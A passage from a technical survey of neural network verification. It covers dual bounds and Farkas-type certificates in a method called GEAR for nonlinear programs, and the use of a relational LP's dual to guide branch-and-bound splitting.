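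*GEAR* extends the construction to general nonlinear programs. It propagates a linear bound for the objective and for each constraint, then combines them with nonnegative multipliers to bound the whole program by weak duality. A combination of the constraints alone that stays positive over the box is again a Farkas-type certificate that no solution exists there. The correspondence with the LP is weaker than for ReLU networks. An LP relaxation of a product of two variables keeps all the planes that bound the product over a box, while the backward pass uses one plane per product, chosen by the sign of the product's coefficient. The multipliers from the backward pass are feasible for the LP with all the planes, but they reach the LP's optimum only if one plane per product is enough.

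The dual can also guide branching. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) handles properties that relate several runs of a network, such as a limit on how far two outputs may differ. The usual dual can't be used to rank neurons for splitting here, because it leaves out the constraints that tie the runs together. The paper therefore derives the dual of its relational LP and uses it to extend BaBSR's estimate of how much each split would help.
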